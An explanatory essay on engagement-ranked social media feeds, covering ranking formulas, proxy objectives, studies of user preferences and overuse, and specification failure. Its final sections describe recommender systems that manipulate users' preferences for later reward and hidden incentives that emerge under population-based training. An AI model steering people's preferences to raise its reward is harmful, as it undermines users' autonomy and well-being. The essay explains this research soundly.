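# Engagement-optimizing recommender systems: corporate misuse, specification failure or structural risk?

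## How an engagement-ranked feed works and who wants what from it

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, LinkedIn and X all use one to fill the feed, the scrolling list of posts or videos that appears when someone opens the app. Some selection is unavoidable. According to Meta's *How machine learning powers Facebook's News Feed ranking algorithm* (2021), the average Facebook user had more than 1,000 posts a day to choose from, which is more than almost anyone reads.

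Instagram and Twitter (now X) used to put the newest post first. Both gave that up in 2016, and most large platforms now order their feeds mainly by predicted engagement, according to Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a paper based on a workshop where people from seven platforms compared notes with academics. Engagement means recorded user behaviour, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares, watch time and return visits. (The workshop paper counts return visits separately, under the name retention.)

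A company can record whether a person watched a post to the end or commented on it, but it cannot directly record whether the post was worth their time. The system therefore optimizes engagement as a proxy, a measurable substitute for what is actually wanted. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that this practice assumes behaviour is a useful guide to what people want, need or value, and that the assumption holds only imperfectly. She links the mismatch to rising mental health problems among adolescents, political polarization and a loss of trust, but notes that researchers still debate how far social media causes the mental health problems.

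### From a pool of posts to a ranked feed

X offers the clearest view of how such a feed works because it has published parts of its ranking code since 2023. The description released with the code in May (X, 2026) sets out the whole sequence of steps, and a further release in August added the numbers that control them. However, outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) also found 13 points at which the 2025 version depended on a model, list or setting that X had left out.

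Each time a user opens X's "For You" feed, the software gathers candidate posts from the accounts the user follows and from the rest of the platform. To search the rest of the platform, a retrieval model converts the user's history and every post into lists of numbers, then picks the posts whose lists are most similar to the user's. Bekavac and Mayer report that the 2025 code gathered about 1,700 candidates per request. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked. Facebook runs a lightweight model early on to cut the pool to about 500 posts, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*.

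For each candidate, a larger model then estimates the probability that this user will take each of the 15 actions listed in X's description. Most are friendly or neutral, such as liking, replying, reposting, clicking or lingering. Four are negative: marking the post "not interested", muting its author, blocking its author and reporting the post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the repository, counts about sixty predictions in the August code.

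The model makes these estimates from the user's record of likes, replies and shares, so the same post gets different predictions for different people. The estimates partly reflect habit. *Baseline and Incremental*, by Meta engineers Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), found that Instagram's prediction of a like had a rank correlation of 0.69 with how often the viewer had liked posts in the past, so much of the prediction reflected the viewer rather than the post.

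A simple formula then turns the predictions into one number, the ranking score. Staff assign a weight to each action. The software multiplies each weight by the predicted probability of that action and adds up the results:

ranking score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

As an invented example, suppose a like has a weight of 1, a comment 15 and a reshare 30, and the software has two posts to rank for the same user.

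| Action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: weight × probability | Post B: probability | Post B: weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Comment | 15 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Reshare | 30 | 0.002 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.12 |
| **Ranking score** | | | **0.31** | | **0.61** |

The feed ranks Post B first because its score is nearly twice Post A's. But if 100 such users saw both posts, about ten would like Post A and four would like Post B. Almost three-quarters of Post B's score comes from a 3% chance of a comment, and the score would be the same whether that comment was a thank-you or an insult.

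The order also depends heavily on the weights. If staff cut the comment weight to 2 and the reshare weight to 5, Post A scores 0.13 and Post B 0.12, so the two swap places even though the posts, the user and the predictions are unchanged. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, make the same distinction in X's code between predicting a reaction, which is a forecasting task, and deciding how much the reaction is worth, which is a judgment by the platform. In 2023 X gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. The weights it published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5. Facebook's 2018 overhaul was also a change of weights.

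Negative actions carry negative weights, and X's weight for a report is −234. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply the predicted probability that one viewer will act. The formula does not count the likes or reports a post has already received, so the claim that soon spread, that one report cancels 468 likes, is wrong. Reports are very rare, so their small predicted probability needs a large weight to affect the order. In the invented example, a report weight of −200 and a 0.2% chance that this user reports Post B would take 0.4 off its score, enough to drop it below Post A.

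X's software re-ranks posts after scoring them. The model scores each candidate independently of the others, so a plain sort could fill the screen with one prolific author or ten versions of the same joke. In the August code, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. Another step moves down posts that closely resemble ones already chosen. The software selects 50 posts and shows 35, because a final round of checks removes some, for instance as spam or gore.

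Other companies re-rank differently. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, generates about 70 alternative lists from 60 candidate videos and uses a separate model to pick the best one, according to *SWIM* (2026), a paper on that model.

### How staff choose the weights

Companies set the weights by experiment, since no theory establishes that a comment is worth, say, fifteen likes. Instagram's engineers tune theirs with Bayesian optimization, which tries settings on live traffic and uses the results so far to choose what to try next. The search aims to improve a few headline numbers, which Chen and colleagues call north-star metrics. Staff also test every new term in the formula by giving the changed feed to a random group of users and comparing them with a group that keeps the old one. Since a new term is only a configuration change, it can be added or removed within hours. Weights therefore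 change often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted after X's first release.

Engineering papers indicate what counts as success in such tests. LinkedIn's new ranking model raised time spent by 2.10% and likes, comments and shares by 3.52%, according to *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026). In the *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026), TikTok's engineers report that adding a new source of candidates for one category of content raised engagement with that category by about 4.1% and overall engagement by 0.01%. When Kuaishou tested its new list-picking model on 5% of its traffic for seven days, time in the app rose by 0.351% and a measure of retention by 0.048%.

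These percentages are small, but they apply to very large audiences. Kuaishou has more than 400 million daily users, who spend an average of over two hours a day in the app. If the gain held for all of them, it would add about 25 seconds per person each day, or about 2.8 million hours in total.

It is easy to say that a platform "maximizes engagement" and harder to say what that means. Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels at which a company can pursue a number:

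- the topline goals of a team or the whole company, such as daily users or revenue
- the goals a team must meet over six to twelve months, which staff measure against a group of users who did not get the new features
- the results of a one- or two-week test that inform whether a change launches
- the predictions inside the ranking formula itself.

Engagement usually appears at more than one of these levels. The formula adds up predicted clicks and comments, and staff judge the formula partly by whether clicks and viewing went up. A weight that raises activity for two weeks can pass this test whatever its effect over two years. Companies often want to know which weights keep people coming back in the long run, but the workshop participants described this as a hard statistical problem with no agreed solution. Experiments need to be large and long, so a company can try only a few of the possible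 settings. Observational data is more plentiful, but it mixes the effect of the ranking with differences between users.

### Why engagement became the target

Platforms rank by engagement partly because they have so much data on it. Every session produces clicks and pauses without anyone having to ask for them. A survey question such as "Is this post worth your time?" reaches a small fraction of users, and many of them will ignore it. Companies do use surveys, and some train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform at the workshop reported that these predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's actual answers. Ziv Epstein, first author of a study of X's feed, also says in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that platforms use engagement as their main measure of interest because it is easy to measure.

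Engagement data also arrives quickly. Facebook's engineers wanted to know whether an article had received many likes even if it was only minutes old, and whether a particular user had liked many other posts a minute earlier. A person's considered view of how they spent the month arrives far too late for these uses, and too late for a two-week test.

Most social media companies don't charge users and earn most of their income by selling advertisers space in the feed. When users spend more time there, the company can show more ads and record more of their behaviour, which helps it choose which ad to show to whom. Cooper and Arnao, of the Knight-Georgetown Institute at Georgetown University, explain that a company that cannot raise the price for its users has a strong reason to raise what advertisers will pay. Advertisers pay for attention, and user actions are a reliable sign of it.

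Ranking by engagement also increased use of the platforms, as the companies had hoped. Several platforms have kept a group of users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years, and the workshop participants reported that these users spend substantially less time on the platform and are less likely to keep coming back. In Twitter's long-running group, people saw about 38% fewer posts a day. These comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of engagement ranking, since the normal feeds also rank on other things and the chronological ones often keep some quality filters, but the direction of the effect is fairly clear.

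### Who wants what

Users come to a feed for news, entertainment, company or a way to pass the time. They also have views about how much time to spend on it and what they would rather not see. These views make up their reflective preferences, meaning what they would choose on consideration, as opposed to what they do in the moment. Users can express these preferences by, for example, muting an author or marking a post as unwelcome, and X's formula weights these signals heavily. But on most platforms, few people use such controls.

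The firm wants revenue in the long term as well as now, so it has a reason to care whether people come back. It also has to keep regulators, app stores and the press reasonably content, and Cunningham and colleagues add that some companies care about quality for ethical reasons. Most platforms therefore give substantial weight to quality scores, which mark down content such as clickbait and spam, even where this loses some engagement in the short run.

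Advertisers want the attention of likely customers, and they do not want their brand next to something gruesome. As a last step after ranking, X's software by default separates posts that are safe for brands from those that are not, then rearranges the feed so that ads appear only beside safe posts. An ordinary post can therefore move solely because of ad placement.

Creators, the people and organizations who post, want an audience, and many want to know why they have lost one. According to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, the August release included a tool that lets anyone who has posted ten or more times in the past month download a file showing whether X has put labels on their account or posts. Newcomers are at a disadvantage because a post that nobody has seen has no record of engagement. X's code can lift one post from an author with fewer than 1,000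 followers to around the fifteenth place in a feed. Creators also adapt to the ranking. Bekavac and Mayer mention a small literature of blog posts in which people search X's code for ways to reach a larger audience.

The wider public, including people who never open the app, has an interest in fair elections, public health and the safety of children, all of which a feed may affect. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they pose to these interests, and it names the design of recommender systems as a factor. X's ranking score has no obvious place for these interests, since every term in the sum is a prediction about what the viewer will do. The system can account for them only through other parts, such as filters or quality scores.

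These wants overlap a good deal. A feed nobody uses is no help to readers, gives creators no audience and gives advertisers no reason to pay. Nearly everyone is better off without spam. Sometimes the overlap takes time to show. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks. After three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. A company that relied only on a two-week test might well have dropped the change.

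These interests diverge when a post raises engagement but harms someone. The platform still earns ad revenue from an hour of scrolling that a user regrets the next morning. A post attacking other people can bring its author more readers and the platform more comments, but it harms the people attacked, some of whom may not have an account.

When a feed does well by the company's measures but leaves its users or the public worse off, there are three possible explanations. Specification failure means that the people who built the system gave it an objective that left out or misstated part of what they wanted. Corporate misuse means that the company knew its system was wronging people and kept using it that way. Structural risk means that competition for attention and advertising would have led almost any company in the same position to build much the same feed.

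## Engagement as a stand-in for what users want

People who say a feed should serve its users' interests can mean at least three things by "interests": users' behaviour (what they click, watch and come back to), their reflective preferences (what they would choose after thinking it over), and their well-being (how their lives go, including their mood, sleep and relationships).

Suppose a woman opens a video app late at night to check on a wildfire near her parents' town. A two-minute report says the fire is ten miles away and still spreading. The app then plays videos of strangers arguing about who started it, and she watches for an hour. Judging by her behaviour, she much preferred the arguments. If asked the next morning, she would say she was glad she saw the report and wished she had skipped the arguments. Her well-being is a separate matter, because the report kept her awake over something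 she could do nothing about. She might have had a better night without it, but she would still rather have known.

Software needs a more definite target than "users' interests". *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that even a simpler goal, such as keeping users entertained, does not determine which post to show to which person at a given moment. Engagement can determine this, and a company that ranks by it has in effect chosen to measure users' interests by their behaviour. This relies on what economists call revealed preference, the assumption that people's actions show what they want. The alternative is to ask people, which yields their stated preferences.

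Lerman argues that behavioural data is skewed towards quick, emotional reactions. These are more frequent than considered judgments and more consistent from one person to the next, so they are easier to predict. A system trained to predict behaviour will therefore learn more about people's quick reactions than about their considered judgments.

### An impulsive self and a deliberating self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of how engagement can mislead even a company whose only aim is to make users happy. They compare the company to the host of a party where a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

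In the model, a user scrolls through a stream of items, and two selves share control. The impulsive self reacts first. If an item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the deliberating self decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the deliberating self's preferences as the user's actual preferences. Four quantities determine what happens:

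- moreishness (p), the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self
- span (q), the probability, after each item, that the deliberating self still wants more
- value (v), the average worth of an item to the deliberating self while it still wants more
- the outside option (W), the worth of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.

A session starts with items that the deliberating self wants. There are 1/(1 − q) of these on average, and each brings a net benefit of v − W. At some point the deliberating self has had enough, but the user cannot leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of them costs the user W, because the user gets nothing from the item and could have been doing something else. Adding the two parts gives:

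average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The deliberating self can foresee all this, so if the net benefit would be negative, the user does not open the app.

The table uses invented numbers, with v = 3 and W = 1, to compare two ways of changing the same feed.

| Feed | p | q | Items wanted | Extra items watched | Session length | Net benefit |
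|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| Holds interest longer | 0.5 | 0.923 | 13 | 1 | 14 | 25 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from 6 items to 14. One leaves the user with almost no benefit, while the other nearly triples the benefit, but the company cannot tell them apart because it observes only session length.

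If staff keep raising the moreishness of the original feed, sessions grow to 15 items when p reaches about 0.91, at which point the net benefit is zero. With any further increase, the user stops opening the app and engagement drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever moreishness is the only thing that varies, the setting that maximizes engagement leaves the user with no net benefit. They link this result to people who use a platform heavily and then suddenly delete their accounts.

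Moreishness can benefit users. A gripping documentary may hook the impulsive self and also be worth more to the deliberating one. If that value rises steeply enough with moreishness, some extra moreishness improves the user's session, but a company that maximizes engagement will still choose more than is best for the user.

Engagement can also mislead when the impulsive self plays no part. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Suppose learning to fix a leaking tap is worth 10 to a man. A clear tutorial teaches him in one video. A confusing series takes eight videos, so each is worth 1.25. Neither is moreish (p = 0), and the time for each video is again worth 1.

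| | Videos watched | Value per video | Total value | Cost of time | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear tutorial | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Confusing series | 8 | 1.25 | 10 | 8 | 2 |

A feed that maximizes engagement will offer a man who wants to mend a tap an eight-part series on the repair. He needs all eight parts, and each is worth slightly more to him than the time it takes, so watching them isn't a lapse of self-control. A screen-time limit would only stop him before he finished the repair.

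According to one of the paper's theorems, if the content that maximizes engagement is worse for the user than the best available content, it must be either more moreish, or longer in span and lower in value.

A second theorem shows that engagement is a safe guide when no content is very moreish and all content has roughly the same value. For example, suppose items are worth 3, give or take 0.1, none has more than a 5% chance of hooking the user, and the ideal session averages five items. Maximizing engagement then reduces the user's benefit by at most about 1.2, out of a possible total of more than 9. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, which a host can safely refill.

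Companies have some ways to tell whether their content is moreish. If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, moreishness is a likely cause. If many users leave as soon as the feed suggests a break, they were probably staying on impulse. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

The model holds users' tastes fixed, so it leaves out preference shift, a change in what users want that the recommendations themselves cause. It also assumes that users correctly predict how long they will spend on the app each time they open it. In the model, users quit when their net benefit from the app falls to zero, but users who underestimate that time will keep opening an app that makes them worse off.

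### When the objective leaves something out

An objective can also cause problems by capturing only part of what people want. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyze when such omissions do serious damage, using a content feed as an example.

The designer of this feed cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and overall value is the sum of the four. Because they compete for users' limited attention and for space on the screen, the model caps the sum of their squares at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being extremely hard, so the designer tells the system to maximize only revenue and engagement quality. The table follows the system from an invented starting point, assuming that none of the four can fall below zero.

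| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and community well-being, each | Proxy (sum of the first two) | Overall value (sum of all four) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system does what the designer hoped. After the midpoint, the proxy keeps rising while overall value falls. The last step raises the proxy by about 0.1 and lowers overall value by 1.9.

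Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers any number of valued things, of which the objective mentions only some. It assumes that:

- more of each thing is always better
- resources are limited, and more of any one thing uses up more of them
- pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable (formally, the states that are both feasible and at least as good as any given level form a compact set)
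- at least one omitted thing can fall very low
- the system pursues the same objective as far as it will go.

Under these assumptions, overall value eventually falls below any given level, provided that the omitted thing can fall far enough. This holds for any objective that leaves something out, whatever method the system uses to pursue that objective.

If a feed still has some diversity, the system can give up a little of it and use the freed attention to raise revenue. That raises the proxy, so the system can settle only when the things the proxy omits have reached their minimum. This does lasting damage because revenue has diminishing returns. Each extra bit is worth less for the attention it takes, until the trade is no longer worth making. The system keeps making it because its objective doesn't include the loss.

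A real feed meets several of these assumptions. Its objective is certainly incomplete, since a ranking score like X's adds up predictions about one viewer's actions. Objectives can be incomplete for reasons other than carelessness. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare them to business contracts, which usually leave things out because a complete contract would be impossible or too expensive to write. Attention is also limited. A feed can get more of it by keeping people up later, but that takes time from sleep, which the score also omits. Diminishing returns are plausible, since a tenth angry post in a row probably holds people's attention less well than the first.

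The theorem's other assumptions fit real feeds less well. Companies often change the weights in their objective rather than pursue a fixed one to the end, and their filters and quality scores protect some of what the engagement predictions miss. Goods that the objective omits do not always lose out. For example, YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos did not reduce watch time in the end. Users can also leave, which puts some limit on how badly a feed can treat them, although Cooper and Arnao argue that lock-in and the fear of missing out keep people on platforms they don't much like. A post may also harm people without accounts, who cannot protect themselves by leaving. The theorem is therefore better evidence of the direction of the pressure on a real feed than of its size.

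The theorem also defines loss by what the designer values. If a company never cared about community well-being, its objective did not misstate what the company wanted, and the decline in well-being is a loss only to other people.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose to keep revising the objective. A designer who stopped the system at the midpoint of the table would have kept the full 20. They prove that if the designer regularly resets the objective to whatever matters most at the time, and the system moves slowly and wastes nothing, each round improves the outcome. But the designer has to notice when diversity has become the scarcer good. That requires some way to measure diversity, which the objective omitted partly because it was hard to measure.

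Researchers often discuss such failures as examples of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people make it a target. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates them to an older problem in economics, in which an employer rewards what can be measured and gets more of that instead of what they wanted.

### What users say about the posts they get

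In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether Twitter's feed in February 2023 departed from what users said they wanted. They recruited 806 US users through a crowd-working site and had them install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, about twenty each, in random order, saying what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

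The table gives the difference in ratings between the engagement-ranked tweets and the newest ones, in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings vary from tweet to tweet. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
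| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Among political tweets, the engagement ranking also favoured those that were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 on each measure. Readers felt worse about their opponents after seeing the tweets it selected (−0.17), but across all tweets they felt slightly happier (+0.12).

Overall, users liked the engagement-ranked tweets a little better than the newest ones. That gain is tiny compared with the effect on behaviour, since people with a chronological feed used Twitter much less. For political tweets, the ranking did worse than showing the newest ones.

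Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed made up of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of about twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked one, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side, apparently because people didn't mind hostility aimed at the other side. When the researchers used hostility to break ties between equally wanted tweets, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side.

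The side effect may depend on the small pool of tweets, half of which Twitter's engagement ranking had selected. That pool may have had too few civil posts from the other side for anyone to choose. The side effect may also be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues cite a Facebook study in which ranking by stated preference reduced the share of posts from people of the user's own race or religion.

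The audit has other limits. The participants were younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats, and the researchers saw their feeds at a single point in time. In the 2023 preprint, Milli and colleagues add that people may have tired of answering the same questions about twenty tweets. They also note that Twitter's ranking influences whom people follow, so even the chronological feed did not wholly reflect users' own choices.

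A newer audit of X suggests that some kinds of engagement are better guides than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 US users in autumn 2024 how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as caring for others, tradition and security. They used a language model to label the values in posts from the accounts those people followed. The posts matched people's values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But among these posts, those X's ranking favoured tended to express values that people cared about less (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a second study it appeared only for them, while Republicans had a very slight match.

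People's likes and reposts matched their values reasonably well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but their replies did not (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats). Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply to posts to object to them, and that X's software then shows them more posts like those. In 2023 X gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like, which would have made this worse. The explanation is plausible but still needs a causal test, and replies made up only 6.8% of recorded engagement.

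### How much time people would rather not spend

Audits of individual posts cannot show whether people spend more time on a feed than they would choose to. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied this question in a field experiment, reported in *Digital Addiction* (2022) and revisited in their policy brief, *Digital addiction* (2026). In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 US adults through Facebook ads. Each participant installed an Android app that recorded time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers count all of these as social media, although people also use browsers for many other things.

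To test for habit, they paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, this group was still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than people who had received no offer, because the earlier cut had made it easier to keep using them less.

To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave some participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and the tool blocked the app once the user reached it. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but 89% of the group used the tool. Their use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Participants were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. This demand for limits is hard to explain if behaviour reveals what people want, because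 someone who wants to stop after half an hour could do so without the tool.

Allcott and colleagues combined these results with an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, which habit makes worse, account for 31% of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. The estimate was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

The effects on well-being were much smaller. The payments raised an overall index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. The limits raised it by 0.04, which could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from better concentration and less distraction, and neither treatment significantly affected happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. Two other experiments with Allcott as lead author had similar results. In the first, published in 2020, people who gave up Facebook for four weeks improved by 0.09 standard deviations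 on a similar index. In the second, published in 2025, people who gave up Facebook or Instagram for five weeks improved by about 0.05.

People can spend far more time on their phones than they would choose to and be only slightly less happy as a result. They can also benefit a lot from an app they overuse. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs about $20 billion a year in the United States, while estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

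The deactivation experiments concern well-being and do not test the 31% estimate, which depends on the economic model as well as the data. The estimate could be too high because the researchers guided participants through setting their limits, and a tool without guidance would probably have had less effect. It could also be too low, because it rises when the researchers reweight their sample to resemble the US population, and because the experiment took place before short-form video became so widespread. All the participants were adults, with an average age of 34, so the results provide little evidence about children.

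### Paternalism, and the trouble with surveys

It may seem presumptuous to tell someone who has just watched an hour of arguments that she did not want to. Economists have traditionally trusted choices over statements, because what people say may not predict what they do and may reflect what they think the questioner wants to hear. Kleinberg and colleagues adopt the deliberating self's point of view without arguing that it is the right one. A man who says in a survey that he wants documentaries, then happily spends the evening watching dog videos, may have been wrong about what he wanted.

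This objection is strong against anyone who would override what users want for the sake of their well-being, for instance by hiding the wildfire report from the woman who asked for it because it will worry her. It is much weaker against paying attention to what users themselves say. The participants who set time limits were also making a choice, and they gave it more thought than most people give to the next swipe. A company that ranks by engagement doesn't leave users to their own choices either, because its staff have already decided how much weight a reply gets relative to a request to see less.

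The objection is also a good reason to prefer voluntary tools to universal rules. Before the experiment, about 42% of Allcott and colleagues' participants did not want to change how much they used their phones, and a universal cap would restrict them for no benefit they recognize. But voluntary tools will miss some people who would benefit, because the 2022 article also found that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems. Whoever sets the defaults for those people must make some judgment on their behalf.

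Users could in principle correct the feed themselves by ignoring what they do not want more of. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, extends the two-selves model to users who try this. For example, someone who wants calm music at work but loves a singer whose songs distract her has to turn down songs she would enjoy now to get better suggestions later. Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead, and the rest end up with the feed that maximizes engagement. Adding an extra click that means "not this" greatly reduces the foresight users need, even though the click is a small nuisance.

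Another objection, that surveys are proxies too, is correct. Answers can depend on how the question is worded and how tired the person is, and most users never answer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies to a feed that maximizes survey scores as much as to one that maximizes clicks. The feed that Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences is a mild example, since it gave people more of what they asked for but less contact with the other political side, which nobody had asked them about.

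Surveys are still useful because their errors differ from those of engagement data. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them mainly as a check. A company can ask people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too moreish, and the company should rely less on engagement. It can also ask people how long they meant to stay and compare the answers with how long they did. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against making a smaller gap the new target, though, because a company could eliminate the gap by driving every user away.

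## Recommenders that change what their users want

Kleinberg and colleagues' model holds a user's tastes fixed, but real tastes change, partly because of what people watch. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that software built to maximize clicks can exploit this. He wrote that the solution is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", because the software can then reliably supply things they will click. Russell added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and named the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

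Every medium changes its audience to some extent. A cookery programme can give viewers a taste for cooking without anyone having planned it. Russell makes the more specific claim that the software picks certain posts because they change the user in a way that brings more reward later. A researcher commenting on the essay *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* calls this "incentivized influence", to distinguish it from accidental side effects. The researcher also points out that the software does not necessarily have an incentive to make users more predictable. If people with erratic tastes engaged more, making tastes erratic would bring the software more reward.

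### Why it matters how far ahead the software looks

According to the same comment, most recommender systems are myopic, meaning that they choose each post for the engagement it is likely to get right now. X's ranking score works this way, since it adds up predictions about a single post. Reinforcement learning instead trains software by trial and error to earn the largest total reward over a sequence of steps, so a choice that earns little now can be the best one if it leads to more later.

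Suppose an app shows a woman one post on each of two visits. The first post may affect her whether or not she clicks it. The table gives invented probabilities that she clicks the first post and that she clicks the best post available on her second visit.

| First post | Chance of a click now | Chance of a click next time | Expected clicks over two visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local news report | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
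| Clickbait | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Alarming partisan video | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Software that looks one step ahead picks the clickbait, which makes her trust the feed less, while software that looks two steps ahead picks the partisan video. She is less likely to click that video than the clickbait or the news report, but it makes her more interested in partisan videos. This strategy works only if the video changes her interests a lot. If it raised the chance of a second click to 0.6 instead of 0.9, its total would be 0.9 and the software would pick the news report.

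Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze both effects in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one of their examples, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. At first he rates seeing one at −100 points, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later one at +100. Software that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings, each made at the time, will start to convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

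They also prove a more general result. Suppose a person can have one of two sets of preferences, and the software can move them from the first to the second but not back. If the software can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could without the change, then every optimal strategy over a long enough period includes making it. The theorem does not give the length of that period for a real feed. Shorter horizons are not always safer, since they can favor clickbait, which increases reward only in the short run. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

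Companies have moved some way in this direction. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system that Pinterest now uses in several parts of its app. When ranking content, the system also predicts later behaviour, including whether people will engage more deeply during the session and whether they will start using Pinterest for something outside their established interests. In live tests, these additions consistently improved measures of engagement and retention. Someone who has only looked at kitchens may be glad to discover gardens, but the system is now rewarded when its users take up something new, which a prediction of the next click does not capture.

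### Incentives that appear when the training changes

A myopic objective does not guarantee myopic behaviour. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied software that changes its own future inputs, as a feed does when it drives some users away or makes others more interested in a topic. They call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learning method would not find it even with plenty of training. A different method may find it even if the objective stays the same.

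One of their tests is a simple game in which the software repeatedly chooses to defect or cooperate. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, while cooperating adds a full point to the next one. The researchers set the software to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should always defect. Cooperating is a failure because it means the software is giving up reward now to improve its conditions later.

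Learners passed the test under ordinary training. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed the test by cooperating. Those that happened to cooperate had better conditions by the time the training process compared scores, so it kept and copied them. None of them had to look ahead. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, failed in three of five runs even without this selection, because its estimates mixed up the effects of its current choice with those of its previous one.

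Feeds undergo a similar selection when staff tune the ranking formula by experiment. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) that this kind of retraining and tuning could favour long-term manipulative strategies even when each model predicts only short-term behaviour. Tests that last one or two weeks probably limit the effect, since they would miss any strategy that takes months to increase engagement.

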